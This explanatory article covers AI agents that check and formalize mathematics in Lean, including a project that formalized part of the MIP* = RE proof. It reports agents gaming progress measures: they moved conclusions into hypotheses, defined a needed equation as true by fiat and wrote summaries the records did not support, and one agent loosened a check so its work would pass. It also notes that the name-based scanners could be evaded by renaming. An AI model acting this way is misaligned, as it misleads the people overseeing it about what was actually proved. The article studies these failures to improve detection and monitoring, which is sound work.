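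KAPPA's zero rate of hidden inputs is partly a result of its design, since She and Wang built it to name every input and then graded all three methods on that. With 23 results, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. The direct agent sometimes went further than KAPPA, proving four of the six inputs that KAPPA had left as conditions in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper. KAPPA does not attempt such proofs because its verdicts are about the argument in the paper.

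KAPPA ends each run by writing a summary for the paper's authors, and a separate agent checks the summary against the records. This agent found between 9 and 25 problems in each of the 14 first drafts, and at least one major problem in 12 of them. Most of the major problems were statements that the records did not support, such as a correction that no reviewer had suggested. An agent that keeps an accurate list of its assumptions may therefore still misreport them to its user.

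A first check of a paper cost between $10 and $65 and took one to three hours. She and Wang note that they checked 42 results, each once, which is too few to estimate error rates. They also point out that they still rely on the agents' review to establish that each Lean statement matches the paper.

### One placeholder and 114 unfinished declarations

In the second project, Lu and colleagues set out to prove a theorem and recorded what went wrong along the way. They had no complete list of faults to check against, so their record can't show what share their checks caught, or how the project would have gone without those checks. Unlike a test on finished papers, though, it can show how agents come to hide assumptions during months of work.

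The theorem MIP\* = RE shows that by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate, a referee can confirm any "yes" answer that a computer program could eventually find. Lu and colleagues formalized one component of the proof, which analyzes a test of whether the provers' answers fit a low-degree polynomial. This component shows that provers who usually pass the test must be answering almost as if they had agreed on one polynomial. Mathematicians had reason to want this checked because an error in the analysis of an earlier test had undermined several papers, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE.

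A system called FormalFlow coordinated the agents, which wrote all the Lean code, while people set goals and resolved discrepancies between the code and the paper. They completed the proof in 63 days. The agents filled the last placeholder on 23 May, and a month later, after more cleanup, the library had 126,367 lines.

The project measured progress by counting placeholders and by keeping a blueprint, a map of the argument that links each claim in the paper to its Lean declarations and records whether their statements and proofs are complete. On 29 April only one placeholder remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the blueprint's 283 target declarations were not fully formalized. On 8 May there was still one placeholder, and 292 of 672 target declarations were not fully formalized.

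The two measures came apart because an agent can remove a placeholder without proving anything. In the backup example, it could replace the first line below with the second:

```
theorem backup_ok  (log : JobFinished) : B := sorry
theorem backup_ok' (log : JobFinished) (b : B) : B := b
```

The first theorem is supposed to derive the backup's completeness from the log, but its proof is missing. The second is fully proved, but anyone who uses it must already have a proof of B. The missing proof is now needed for the next lemma, and an agent working on that lemma can put it off in the same way.

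### A lemma that assumed its own result

The proof works by induction on the number of variables in the polynomial. Each stage has a measurement that agrees with the provers' answers up to some error, which would grow from stage to stage. The self-improvement lemma is supposed to prevent this growth by constructing a better measurement, whose error depends only on the test's settings and how well the provers did.

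On 9 April an agent wrote a version of the lemma that took four extra hypotheses, bundled as `SelfImprovementBridgePackage`. One of them supplied the final properties of the new measurement, which the lemma was meant to prove. The proof did not use the hypothesis that the old measurement agreed with the provers. Three days later the main theorem was also given a bundle of extra hypotheses. This bundle contained the entire conclusion, and the proof was a single line that returned it. If H stands for "the provers pass the test" and Q for the conclusion, the theorem should have been H → Q, but it was H → (Q → Q), which is true for any H and Q.

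A trace like KAPPA's would have shown that the proof of the main theorem never used the hypothesis that the provers pass the test. This is suspicious because the theorem is about passing that test.

An assumption that moves may also be false. To repair the self-improvement lemma, the agents had to solve an optimization problem over matrices, and on 6 May they tried a proof that assumed a matrix inequality, I ≤ Z. With single numbers in place of matrices, one instance of the problem is to choose T between 0 and 1 to maximize T/2. The maximum is 1/2, at T = 1. The companion problem is to find the smallest Z that is at least 1/2. That Z is 1/2, so the assumption that 1 ≤ Z is false, and no later lemma could have proved it. The agents found a proof without the assumption on 19 May and removed the last declarations that used it on 20 June.

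Hypotheses were not the only place where missing work could disappear. Lu and colleagues traced how long it took for anyone, human or automated, to notice three such shortcuts:

| What the paper requires | What the early Lean version did | Time to first detection |
|---|---|---|
| The construction in the self-improvement lemma | took its properties as hypotheses | 31 days |
| An equation between a sum over a graph's edges and a matrix formula | defined the sum as the formula | 29 days |
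| Projections close to a given measurement | supplied a trivial projection on an unrelated space | under a day |

In the second case, the equation held by definition, so there was nothing left to prove. No placeholder, axiom or extra hypothesis revealed this. In the third, an automated reviewer raised the problem, but the code was still merged into the main library.

### Restoring the statements

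On 8 May reviewers rejected a change that would have removed the last placeholder by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. From then on, contributors preferred leaving a placeholder open to adding a hypothesis that was not in the paper. An author of the original paper spent the next two days comparing nine of the Lean statements with the published ones and opened a task for each difference. As agents restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders, the simplest measure of progress, rose from one to ten, but readers could now see what was missing.

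Lu and colleagues also added two scanners. One looks for theorems in which a hypothesis closely resembles the conclusion. The other searches the declarations linked to the paper for words that agents tended to use for unproved steps, such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions". When they later ran the final version of the second scanner on old copies of the library, it flagged 63 declarations in the copy from 6 May and none in copies from 11 May onwards.

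The drop coincides with the day the scanner came into use, but also with the new rules and the human audit, so it is hard to say how much the scanner contributed. The scanner searches for names, so an agent could pass by choosing a different name. Lu and colleagues evidently saw this risk, because they told the agents that renaming alone would not solve the problem. When the count reached zero, the self-improvement lemma still had an unproved step, but by then the project was tracking it openly.

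The scanners and a related check on the blueprint stopped few changes once they were compulsory. Of 4,113 automated runs up to mid-July, 49 failed, only 7 of them because of these checks. Either agents had learned to avoid the patterns or reviewers had caught most problems earlier. Lu and colleagues report that most repairs happened during the agents' own sessions and in review. In one case, an agent loosened a check so that its work would pass, and an audit reversed the change.

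At the end, the main theorem's axiom listing contained no extra assumptions, and people read the theorem's statement and definitions down to Lean's basic terms. Thomas Vidick has since used the library to complete a formal proof of the full MIP\* = RE theorem.

### Assumptions in the published proof

Besides the agents' shortcuts, the formalization revealed unsupported assumptions in the paper itself. Whenever the code and the paper seemed to disagree, an agent wrote a note, and people decided which one to change, if either. Most of the 25 notes led to changes in the Lean code or to no change, but some exposed gaps in the published argument.

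One step of the induction relies on the inequality

(1 + 1/(100*m*)) (*m*² + 3) ≤ (*m* + 1)²

where *m* is the number of variables. The paper justifies it by saying that *m* is at least 2. But the induction starts at *m* = 1, where the left side is 1.01 × 4 = 4.04 and the right side is 4. The authors had stated their assumption in plain words and then used the result in a case where it did not hold. A tighter estimate of one of the errors repaired the step, and the theorem did not have to change.

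Two other gaps did change the theorem. The paper requires the parameter *k* to be at least *md*, where *d* is the maximum degree, but the proof needs *k* to be at least 400*md*. When *d* is 0, the printed condition also allows *k* to be 0, which makes the permitted error zero. Polynomials of degree zero are constants, so provers who answer 0 at one point and 1 at another cannot match any of them without error. The Lean theorem therefore adds the condition that *k* is greater than 0.

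Researchers could also use the project's public history to test monitors. Many of the faulty statements were later corrected, so a researcher could give a monitor the April files and count how many of the displaced assumptions it finds, using the corrections as an answer key. The researcher would have to rule out the possibility that newer models saw the repository in training. But unlike the errors in She and Wang's test papers, these mistakes came from agents trying to finish real work.
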